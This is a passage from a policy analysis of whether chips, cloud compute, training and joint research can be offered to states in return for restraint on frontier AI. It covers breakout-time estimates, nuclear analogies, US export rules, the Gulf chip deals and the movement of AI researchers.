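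The leader's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A legal limit on the leader's models should act like a ceiling, stopping the performance effect for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove a general version of this result. They count better algorithms and hardware as extra compute. For a developer with a constant budget, this "effective compute" grows by a factor a each year. For a leader whose budget also grows, it rises by a larger factor b. If both start with C₀, and P(C) is the performance that compute C produces, the gap after t years is

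P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

The gap eventually shrinks to zero if performance has a maximum, but if performance can rise without limit, the gap lasts unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute. In chess, for instance, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a larger computer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans. But the length of the tasks that a model can complete has no obvious maximum.

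Some dangerous capabilities resemble the chess case. A model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon may already enable most of the possible harm, so that a better model would add little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for such capabilities, controls on compute only delay a rival. Giving the rival chips would shorten that delay.

The length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates differ widely:

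- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given performance falls two- to sixfold a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, looks only at capabilities that some model has already reached.

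In this invented example, an agreement forbids a fixed AI capability. The recipient has 1% of the compute needed to train a model with that capability, and the provider gives it enough chips to reach 10%. The table shows how long the recipient must wait before algorithms improve enough for it to train the model on its own chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait without the gift | Wait with the gift |
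|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

The donated chips halve the wait in every row, saving about two years when algorithms improve slowly but only about seven months when they improve very fast. Restricting research, as Barnett proposes, would therefore make donated chips matter more. If algorithms stopped improving, a recipient with a tenth of the chips could still train the forbidden model by taking ten times as long, say 30 months instead of three. More chips would then be the main way to train it faster.

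The table assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, which is doubtful. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) and found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, technique matters more. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. Some of these techniques are secret, and Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers now publish less about their methods. A provider could remove that obstacle by sharing its methods through training or joint research.

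Large clusters may also gain more from the same algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small training runs. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a large gift of chips adds more capacity than its share of the compute suggests, because the recipient also gets more out of published methods. But the experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI points out that applying their results to modern models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

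Algorithms that need scale would help little once compute stopped growing, so a fixed compute limit could lose its effect more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model in which capabilities stagnate once compute is fixed. But it also suggests that developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were building large systems. Under a compute limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

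### Chips compared with fissile material

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers considers this a weak and temporary bottleneck. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments focus on compute partly because it suits their existing export control methods, although performance also depends on data and algorithms.

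Barnett is more optimistic about tracking new chips, because few factories can make them and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. This disagreement matters less for a restraint agreement than for a global attempt to stop AI from spreading, because a provider mainly needs to know whether this recipient could replace the provider's supply. South Africa produced highly enriched uranium about 11 years after first enriching uranium in a laboratory, and few states could build an advanced chip industry that quickly.

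Chips also lose their value much faster than plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so a data centre that receives no new chips soon becomes expensive to run for its output. Donated chips are therefore less dangerous over decades than donated fissile material, and their supplier keeps its leverage for longer than the United States did over South Africa.

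The comparison is less reassuring if the recipient breaks out quickly. Chips already in the country keep working after a cut-off, and the recipient needs them only long enough to train a model. It can then use the same chips to train another, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. Hidden chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because, as Hatz notes, they are not radioactive.

### The missing weapons-grade line

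Enrichment levels provide a physical way to separate civilian from military uses of uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons designers generally want about 90%. A supplier can therefore sell reactor fuel and keep the enrichment technology to itself. In an analysis of Atoms for Peace for the blog The Next Frontier, Hatz and a co-author argue that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. This makes it hard to write a bargain that trades benefits for limits on dangerous uses.

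The same cluster can train a weather model or a frontier model, so ordinary chips given for the first purpose can also be used for the second. This makes capacity-building benefits more dangerous than most civilian nuclear aid. Kroenig's finding about sensitive nuclear assistance is also harder to apply to AI, because the closest equivalents are probably large clusters and experience of large training runs, which many harmless projects need too.

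In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns against exaggerating this contrast. She observes that most nuclear proliferation crises involved a dispute about where the line was. States set such lines through political, legal and technical negotiation, because the technology did not determine them. The lines still left much room for argument, as India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion shows.

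States could negotiate a line for AI as well, but every candidate has a weakness. Inspectors could measure training compute, but because algorithms improve, a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that inspectors would need to monitor more and more compute to catch training to the same capability. Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments", under which development may continue unless tests reveal a dangerous capability that the parties defined in advance. Better algorithms would not shift that line, but a test needs a model to examine, so the recipient may already have the forbidden capability when the test detects it. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can detect rising enrichment before anyone has a bomb.

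### Copying, speed and political agreement

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can be copied by anyone who has its weights. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and other states may have no way to verify that a recipient has deleted every copy. Yugoslavia's difficulty in turning nuclear aid into a weapon therefore gives a provider little reason to think that handing over weights is safe. It is more relevant to chips and training, which a recipient still needs a capable organisation to use.

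Unlike a reactor, which makes plutonium but doesn't replace missing physicists, AI might supply some of that capability. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress simply by running. If so, a subscription that looks like a use-only benefit could also build the recipient's capacity.

AI development also moves faster than nuclear development. India tested a device 14 years after starting up the CIRUS reactor, which gave its suppliers time to notice and object. A recipient with a full data centre might need only months, so the same amount of aid leaves providers less time to respond. But if the frontier keeps moving, the aid also becomes obsolete sooner, which helps the provider. Iran's revolutionary government could still use an American reactor from the 1960s for plutonium experiments around 1990, whereas a hostile government that inherited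 20-year-old chips would gain very little from them.

Punishing a breakout would probably be harder than in the nuclear case. According to several works in Hatz's review, governments lack a shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. Even so, suppliers that regard frontier AI as ordinary commerce will have little reason to join a cut-off, unlike France and Canada, which joined one over South Korea. Private companies, which lead AI development, also profit from selling their models widely, so a government that offers benefits in return for restraint may not control every alternative source of AI, even at home.

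## Chips and cloud computing as benefits

A provider can supply compute by letting the recipient own chips, having its companies run data centres in the recipient's country, renting out machines abroad over the internet, or paying for ready-made services that run on those machines. A hospital could get the same diagnostic software through any of these methods, but what the recipient has left if supply stops depends heavily on which one was used.

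The table applies them to the invented state from earlier, which without help would need 10 months to get chips, 5 months to build a data centre and 9 months to train a frontier model. It assumes that the state would need 3 months to take over a foreign company's data centre and that staff who had practised on rented machines could finish training 3 months sooner.

| Form of compute | Where the machines are | What the recipient has after a cut-off | Breakout time |
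|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | At home | Working chips, but no new ones | 9 months |
| Foreign-owned data centre on its soil | At home | Nothing by right, but working chips if it seizes them | 12 months |
| Remote rental of raw machines | Abroad | Models it trained and downloaded, code, staff experience | 21 months |
| Credits for ready-made services | Abroad | The work already done with them | 24 months |

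If a foreign company owned the chips, the other parties in that example, who needed 12 months to respond, would have just enough time to stop a breakout. But they would learn of a seizure on the first day, when the company's staff lost access, whereas a state could start misusing its own chips secretly. Foreign ownership also discourages breakout, because a government that seizes one company's property will struggle to attract other companies.

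A customer that rents raw machines can run any software on them, including software that trains models. A recipient could try to break the agreement by training a frontier model on rented machines and downloading it before the provider noticed. It would have to hide a very large job from the provider, which knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ready-made services, such as translation or document search, do not give the customer the access needed to train a new model.

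### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run, T, depends on the number of operations it needs (C), the number of chips (N), the speed of each chip (f) and the utilisation (u), which is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice:

T = C / (N × f × u)

Suppose a recipient has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. At 40% utilisation, they would together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, completing 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁷ in about 290. That utilisation is realistic for a skilled team, as Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on up to 16,384 chips.

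Leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of December 2026 use about 5 × 10²⁷, though this extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of three. On these figures, the 100,000 chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in about five months but would need four years for a current frontier run.

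The recipient could shorten the four-year training run by waiting for better algorithms. If these cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year (a central estimate from the previous section), the same cluster could match today's frontier model with an eight-month run started a year from now. A provider that only wants to stay ahead might accept this, but 100,000 chips would already be too many under an agreement that permanently forbids today's frontier capability.

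### From running models to training them

A provider might donate a data centre on the understanding that the recipient will only run models there, but the same chips can also train models. To convert the site to training, the recipient would have to shut down the services running on it or move them elsewhere, lock out any foreign operator, install training software, bring in data and test the setup on smaller models first.

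The main physical difference between data centres built for training models and those built for running them is the network between the chips. Training splits one model across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Running a model requires fast links only within the small group of chips that holds one copy of it. A data centre built cheaply for running models may therefore train them slowly. If utilisation fell to 15%, the training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 770 days instead of 290.

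That obstacle is shrinking. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process reinforces the successful ones. Generating those attempts is nearly the same work as answering users, so a data centre designed for running models suits it well. The site may also hold the weights of the provider's own models. Unless the operator had encrypted or erased them, the recipient might be able to use those models instead of training its own.

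### What limits a seizure

A state that has seized a data centre cannot send broken chips back for repair, but it would probably lose only a small share of them during a training run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, of which about 220 came from faulty GPUs or their memory. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day, or 7,200 over a 290-day run. Even if every fault destroyed a chip and the recipient had no spares, it would lose only about 7% of the cluster. Switches, pumps and power equipment fail too, but the recipient could stock spares or take parts from idle machines.

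The interruptions may cause more trouble than the lost chips. Meta's run stopped about every three hours, and a run on 100,000 similar chips might stop every half hour. An experienced team saves its progress often and restarts automatically, but an inexperienced one could lose most of its time to interruptions. A seizure is therefore much more dangerous where local engineers already operate the site.

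Software is a modest obstacle because copies already installed on the machines keep working after the supplier withdraws its updates and support engineers. However, a foreign operator could erase its systems before leaving, which would force the recipient to rebuild them. A supplier could also build technical limits into the chips in advance.

Dependence on local electricity gives the host country an advantage over the provider. The Saudi company Humain plans up to 84 megawatts of capacity for about 27,000 GPUs, or around 3 kilowatts each, so 100,000 similar GPUs would need about 310 megawatts. A state with a weak grid might struggle to sustain that supply, especially if foreign firms maintain its power stations. In a country with plenty of electricity, however, the provider cannot cut off the supply, while the host government can and could use this against the foreign owner.

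Ageing and the lack of replacement chips matter more in the long run, because a seized cluster soon falls behind the frontier. These limits would do little to stop a state from seizing a cluster soon after a large delivery and quickly training one model, which would be its best strategy.

### What survives a cloud cut-off

A provider that ends a rental contract gets its machines back, but the customer can keep the results of its work on them. A recipient that rented 10,000 of the example chips for two years at 40% utilisation would have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train several mid-sized models or one fairly large one. It could have copied the weights home as it went along, together with its training code and cleaned data.

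After a cut-off, the recipient's engineers would still know how to split a model across thousands of chips and how to recover when some of them fail. South Africa's nuclear scientists likewise kept their American training after the fuel shipments stopped. But the recipient would need a new source of chips, and the cut-off would delay it until it found one. That might take a few weeks if a rival cloud company offered similar machines.

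The United States now controls remote rental of advanced chips much as it controls chip exports, at least for Chinese customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the data centre will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The agency calls this a logical extension of its existing controls. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and services that recommend products or posts are exempt.

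The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. Those 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A low threshold still makes sense, because it makes it harder for a customer to avoid the rule by renting from many places at once. The rule adds together data centres that share work as one system, so a customer that wanted 100,000 chips without triggering it would have to use more than 130 unconnected suppliers.

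### The diffusion rule

The United States briefly had a policy designed to keep most countries' compute well below the frontier. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have divided countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought chips freely, and countries under an arms embargo could have bought almost none. Most other countries would each have been limited to 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027.

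That is about 49,000 of the example chips, which would take about 20 months to perform 10²⁷ operations. Approved American cloud companies could build beyond the national limits if each kept no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country. The rule therefore treated foreign-owned data centres as safer than chips a country owned, but still limited them. The rule also put controls on the weights of some advanced models.

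The rule would have imposed limits without offering anyone benefits for accepting them, and industry and US partners objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded most of it. Nobody learned whether the limits would have worked, but *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) argues that they sent other countries a clear signal that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute.

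### The Gulf deals

The administration announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia the same month it dropped the diffusion rule. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American firms. According to Egan, the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due in late October 2026 to start operating that year.

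Permission to export the chips came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Earlier on the day of the authorisation, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

The UAE's position changed on 10 July 2026, when a new US rule removed the licence requirement for many buyers there. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now import advanced chips without a licence:

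- **The UAE government**, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **G42 and its affiliate Core42.** Their approval expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become US companies by then.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence, and restrictions on dangerous uses and users continue to apply. The condition on G42 would turn a locally owned data centre into a foreign-owned one. American courts and regulators would gain more power over the company, but the machines would stay in Abu Dhabi. The government's own approval has no expiry date, and any chips it imports fall in the first row of the table above.

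The next table uses the formula to estimate what such quantities could do. The GB300, counted here as a single processor, performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. The estimates assume 40% utilisation and about 320,000 GB300s per gigawatt, based on the power per GPU in Humain's plan.

| Cluster | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300s | 33 days | 11 months | 4.5 years |
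| 1 gigawatt, about 320,000 GB300s | 4 days | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| One year of UAE imports, 500,000 GB300s | 2 days | 3 weeks | 4 months |

The chips authorised in 2025 would not let either company train a current frontier model in a reasonable time. Stargate UAE would probably be enough to train one if it were completed and devoted to a single run. But American companies would own or rent much of its capacity and use it for their own customers, so the UAE could use all of it only by seizing it. That would put the UAE's foreign assets at risk. Washington could try to freeze Emirati investment in the United States, which the Federal Register notice values at more than $1 trillion.

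Saudi Arabia's deals are looser. Egan describes more than $80 billion of investments between companies in the two countries. In November 2025, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, also to run on Nvidia chips. The 84-megawatt plan dates from October 2026, with a first phase in the last quarter of the year and larger deployments from mid-2027. Humain has also bought from Nvidia's competitors. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports the expansion and an Amazon cloud project due to open in the kingdom that year.

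The Gulf deals are commercial and strategic, not payments for restraint. The July rule does not require the UAE to give up frontier AI, and Dennis and colleagues listed the UAE in early 2025 among the countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. The reasons given in the rule for the UAE's new status are its military cooperation against Iran, its trade and investment, and its own export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the change to US strategy towards Iran and to revenue for American companies. The deals are therefore evidence about how chips affect dependence and capacity, but not about whether a state would keep a promise of restraint.

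### The American export programme

Other countries can now choose from a list of AI packages backed by the US government. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the programme that offers them, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. When it called for proposals in March 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) said that US leadership in AI depends on exporting to allies. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

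The department announced the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026. The group behind each package had to offer every layer of an AI system, from hardware and data to models, security and applications (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as options to choose from. The sellers of a chosen package get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. A second phase opened for applications on 30 November and covers single deals that need not include every layer.

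A complete package can mix capacity-building and use-only benefits in varying proportions. Salesforce's offer runs on American cloud infrastructure and consists largely of AI agents for office and government work, so a customer that lost it would keep little that helped it train a model. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary, lists chips and servers among the hardware a package may include, and the customer would keep these if they were installed in its own building. A provider of benefits for restraint could offer the same items as the programme but would have to sort them by what the customer keeps.

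Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The same criticism would apply to a restraint agreement that offered a country chips it could already buy.

### Do chip exports create dependence?

Egan argues that the United States should supply partners with compute below the frontier while keeping frontier training at home and in its closest allies. In her view, American systems would crowd out Chinese ones, and supplying the world's compute would give the United States leverage over the rules for using it. She also recommends supporting useful applications abroad, so that fewer governments want frontier compute of their own. Her proposal has aims similar to those of a restraint agreement, but it doesn't require partners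 to promise anything.

The Gulf states' access to chips depends on Washington, as events in November 2026 showed. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Hancock writes, the Gulf states' more immediate worry was that Washington might become slower to approve chip exports. Members of Congress used the turmoil to press for stricter export laws. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive, though they might lose momentum. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, before this prediction could be tested. Saudi Arabia's purchases from AMD and Cisco reduce its reliance on Nvidia but not on the United States, since both are American companies.

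The condition on G42, the UAE's leading AI company, is a stronger sign of US leverage. The US government has told G42 to become an American company or apply again for its chips. If G42 complies by April 2027, it will have given up considerable independence to keep its chip supply.

But this leverage depends on chips that the recipient has not yet received. Under a restraint agreement with a fixed limit, the leverage would weaken as the recipient's stock of chips approached the amount needed to build the forbidden model.

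### Do they create rivals?

Egan warns that countries with capital, abundant energy and few planning restrictions could overtake the United States in AI compute unless the deals include adequate safeguards. A 5-gigawatt campus would put much of what frontier development needs in one place, though it would not be enough by itself to overtake the United States.

A recipient can also become a supplier. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, EconoTimes reports. The UAE might then sell compute to a state that the United States had cut off. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports a similar concern among critics of the July rule, who feared that Beijing could end up renting the UAE's computing power. The November rule partly addresses this concern by requiring a licence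 for large rentals to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. It does not stop the UAE from renting to customers in most other countries.

Buyers can also physically move chips to another country. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. It exempts American-owned companies if the exporter files reports, so Washington again treated foreign ownership as a partial safeguard. A provider in a restraint agreement would have to count chips that reached the recipient through such countries as well as those it sent itself.

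Depending on another country for compute can itself encourage a state to build rival frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), puts the US share of global AI compute at about 75%, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. It argues that states without frontier AI must choose between relying on a supplier that could degrade or withdraw its service and falling behind because they use less AI. Renting compute might help them start, but would make them more vulnerable over time. The paper therefore recommends that middle powers build frontier models together. The European Union already plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

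Cost is the main obstacle to such plans. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. They doubt that any single middle power could keep up. Their projections support Egan's expectation that most states will stay dependent if they have to pay for their own chips. A large gift of chips would remove one of the biggest costs of becoming a rival.

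The evidence from 2026 cannot show which effect is larger, because no Gulf state has broken with the United States over AI and Washington has not cut one off. There is more evidence about the provider's reliability. Within two years the United States proposed national limits on chips, abandoned them, approved sales to the Gulf one by one and then gave the UAE licence-free access. It also both loosened and tightened controls on China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review, and the rule on remote access followed ten months later. A government that expected such changes to continue would have good reason to prefer chips on its own soil to cloud credits.

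The deals have also left the United States with less to offer in exchange for restraint. The UAE government can now import advanced chips without a licence in return for its investments and its help against Iran. To get restraint from the UAE later, the United States would have to offer something else or threaten to take that access away.

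## Training, joint research and model access as benefits

Training and joint research are among the most lasting benefits a provider can give, because the provider cannot take back an engineer's knowledge of how to train a large model. It can end a cloud contract, and it can at least try to recover or disable chips it has sent abroad. Training and joint research are also hard to deliver, because much of what developers know is unwritten.

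A provider can end access to its finished models by closing the recipient's account, but the recipient may keep some of the benefit. Developers can now use one model's answers to train another, and models can do some AI research themselves.

### What engineers learn by doing the work

Some knowledge about training models can be published in a paper, such as a network's design or a formula for how performance grows with compute. Anyone can copy it, and whoever shares it still has it. The rest is tacit knowledge, the kind of practical skill that suppliers of nuclear technology often failed to pass on.

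Meta gave outsiders an unusual look at this practical side in 2022, when it published the logbook of the run that trained its OPT-175B language model. Over about two months, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and made it learn in smaller steps. A reader can learn both remedies in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to learn which odd-looking graphs are harmless and which mean that a week of computing was wasted. Engineers mostly learn that by watching runs go wrong alongside someone who has seen it before.

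How a provider trains people may therefore matter more than how many it trains. University courses mostly teach published knowledge, which the recipient could often get anyway, while a year on a team running a large training job teaches much of what is unpublished. Twenty engineers who spent that year at a frontier developer might shorten breakout time more than a thousand graduates who had never used a large cluster would.

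Hands-on skill also fades without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. A restraint agreement could have a similar but milder effect, because engineers who return to a country that forbids large training runs cannot practise them there. But they could still run smaller jobs, and a team two years out of date would be far ahead of one that had never started.

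### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia is the best-known case of a foreign company building AI skills in another country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Bill Gates set up the laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and that its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. American firms set up ventures in China to enter its market and recruit its graduates. Nobody intended the laboratory as aid, and China promised nothing in return.

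In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which let information skip over some layers of a neural network. This made it possible to train much deeper networks, and large language models still use the idea. Microsoft published the method, so the written part of the knowledge was available to everyone.

The four researchers who developed ResNet at Microsoft Research Asia soon left. He Kaiming moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States and later to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while the other three went to Chinese companies. Sun Jian became chief scientist of Megvii, which makes image recognition software, and Zhang Xiangyu joined him there before moving to StepFun, a developer of language models. Ren Shaoqing helped to found Momenta, a self-driving company. More senior alumni of the lab built whole businesses, including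 Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud division.

The laboratory probably built so much capacity because its recruits did original research beside experienced scientists, which passes on tacit knowledge, and because they did it in Beijing. An alumnus could join a Chinese company just by changing jobs, while someone trained in Seattle would also have had to move back to China. When relations between the two countries worsened, Microsoft could limit what the laboratory worked on and offer some of its staff posts abroad, but it had no such control over the people who had already left.

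No one can be sure how well China would have done in AI without Microsoft Research Asia. China already had strong universities, a huge market and investors willing to fund start-ups, and many of its scientists were returning from abroad anyway. In a country with no AI companies, the same laboratory might mainly have trained people who then emigrated.

### DeepSeek's researchers

By 2025 a Chinese company could compete near the frontier with a mostly home-grown staff. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, surprised American developers that January with its reasoning model R1. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who had written the company's main papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an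 American institution, and most of those had gone back to China.

If most of DeepSeek's staff did their work without foreign training, withholding training from a country like China would delay it less than the provider might hope. But the study counts people and cannot measure what each contributed. Tacit knowledge spreads within a team, so the 50 people with foreign experience could have taught the other 150 a lot.

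Researchers can also get foreign training without leaving China. Guo Daya, the first-named author of the R1 paper, did a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University jointly with Microsoft Research Asia. A provider that counted only the visas it issued would miss people trained this way.

Few recipients of a restraint agreement would have China's domestic supply of AI researchers. Foreign training would add proportionally more to the capabilities of a state with only a handful of them, provided the trainees came home.

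### Where AI researchers settle

MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute in Chicago used to run, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. It treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field and used where each person earned their first degree as a guide to where they came from.

| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
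| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

These figures are four years old, but they show how quickly the pattern can change. The share of China's graduates in this group who were working at home rose from about 38% in 2019 to about 60% in 2022, assuming that everyone working in China had also studied there first. The true shares are slightly lower because some people in Chinese institutions come from elsewhere.

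Most researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one. Both sets of figures can be right if the change came mainly from younger people who never left China or who returned soon after a degree. Neither the Carnegie group nor DeepSeek's staff is a fair sample of everyone who trains abroad, because the Carnegie group leaves out people who had gone home before 2019 and DeepSeek's staff leaves out people who never went home.

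A simple calculation shows when sending people abroad helps the home country. Let q be the share of trainees who return, and let each one who returns be worth m times as much to a national AI programme as before. The country gains if

q × m > 1

If 60% return, training has to make each of them about 1.7 times as valuable to make up for those who don't, which a year at a frontier developer could easily do. If only 13% return, as among Carnegie's 100, it has to make each about 7.7 times as valuable. Few people would probably gain that much from training, although someone who comes back to lead a laboratory might. The calculation also leaves out what emigrants teach colleagues at home, and it counts people who would have left anyway as losses. For a small country with few good research jobs, the loss from emigration could still outweigh the gain from training, as Hymans argues it did in Yugoslavia's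 nuclear programme.

This puts the provider's interests at odds with the recipient's. A provider worried about breakout would want its trainees to stay, and could offer them scholarships with a right to settle. The recipient's government would see that as poaching and might insist that its engineers come back. Strict immigration rules in the provider's country would have the same effect, because trainees who were refused work visas would take their skills home.

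### Joint safety research

Safety looks like a natural subject for shared research, because a provider would usually want other countries to get better at it. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

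Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which such work could harm a country that cooperates with a rival:

- **It could improve everyone's AI.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, makes models safer and also more capable.
- **It could help the rival catch up,** either through the results or through knowledge and resources that the partners share for the project.
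- **It could expose secrets outside AI.** To study how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
- **It could create a chance for sabotage,** such as a hidden backdoor in software that the partners build together.

For a restraint agreement, it matters most whether safety research would help the recipient catch up, as a capacity-building benefit does. The likelihood depends on the research topic, and the paper compares four areas.

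| Area | Example | Main danger | Bucknall and colleagues' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Partners may have to reveal how their chips work | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push standards that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing and research software | The same tools can serve ordinary AI development | More challenging |
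| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon | Sensitive knowledge about weapons may leak | More challenging |

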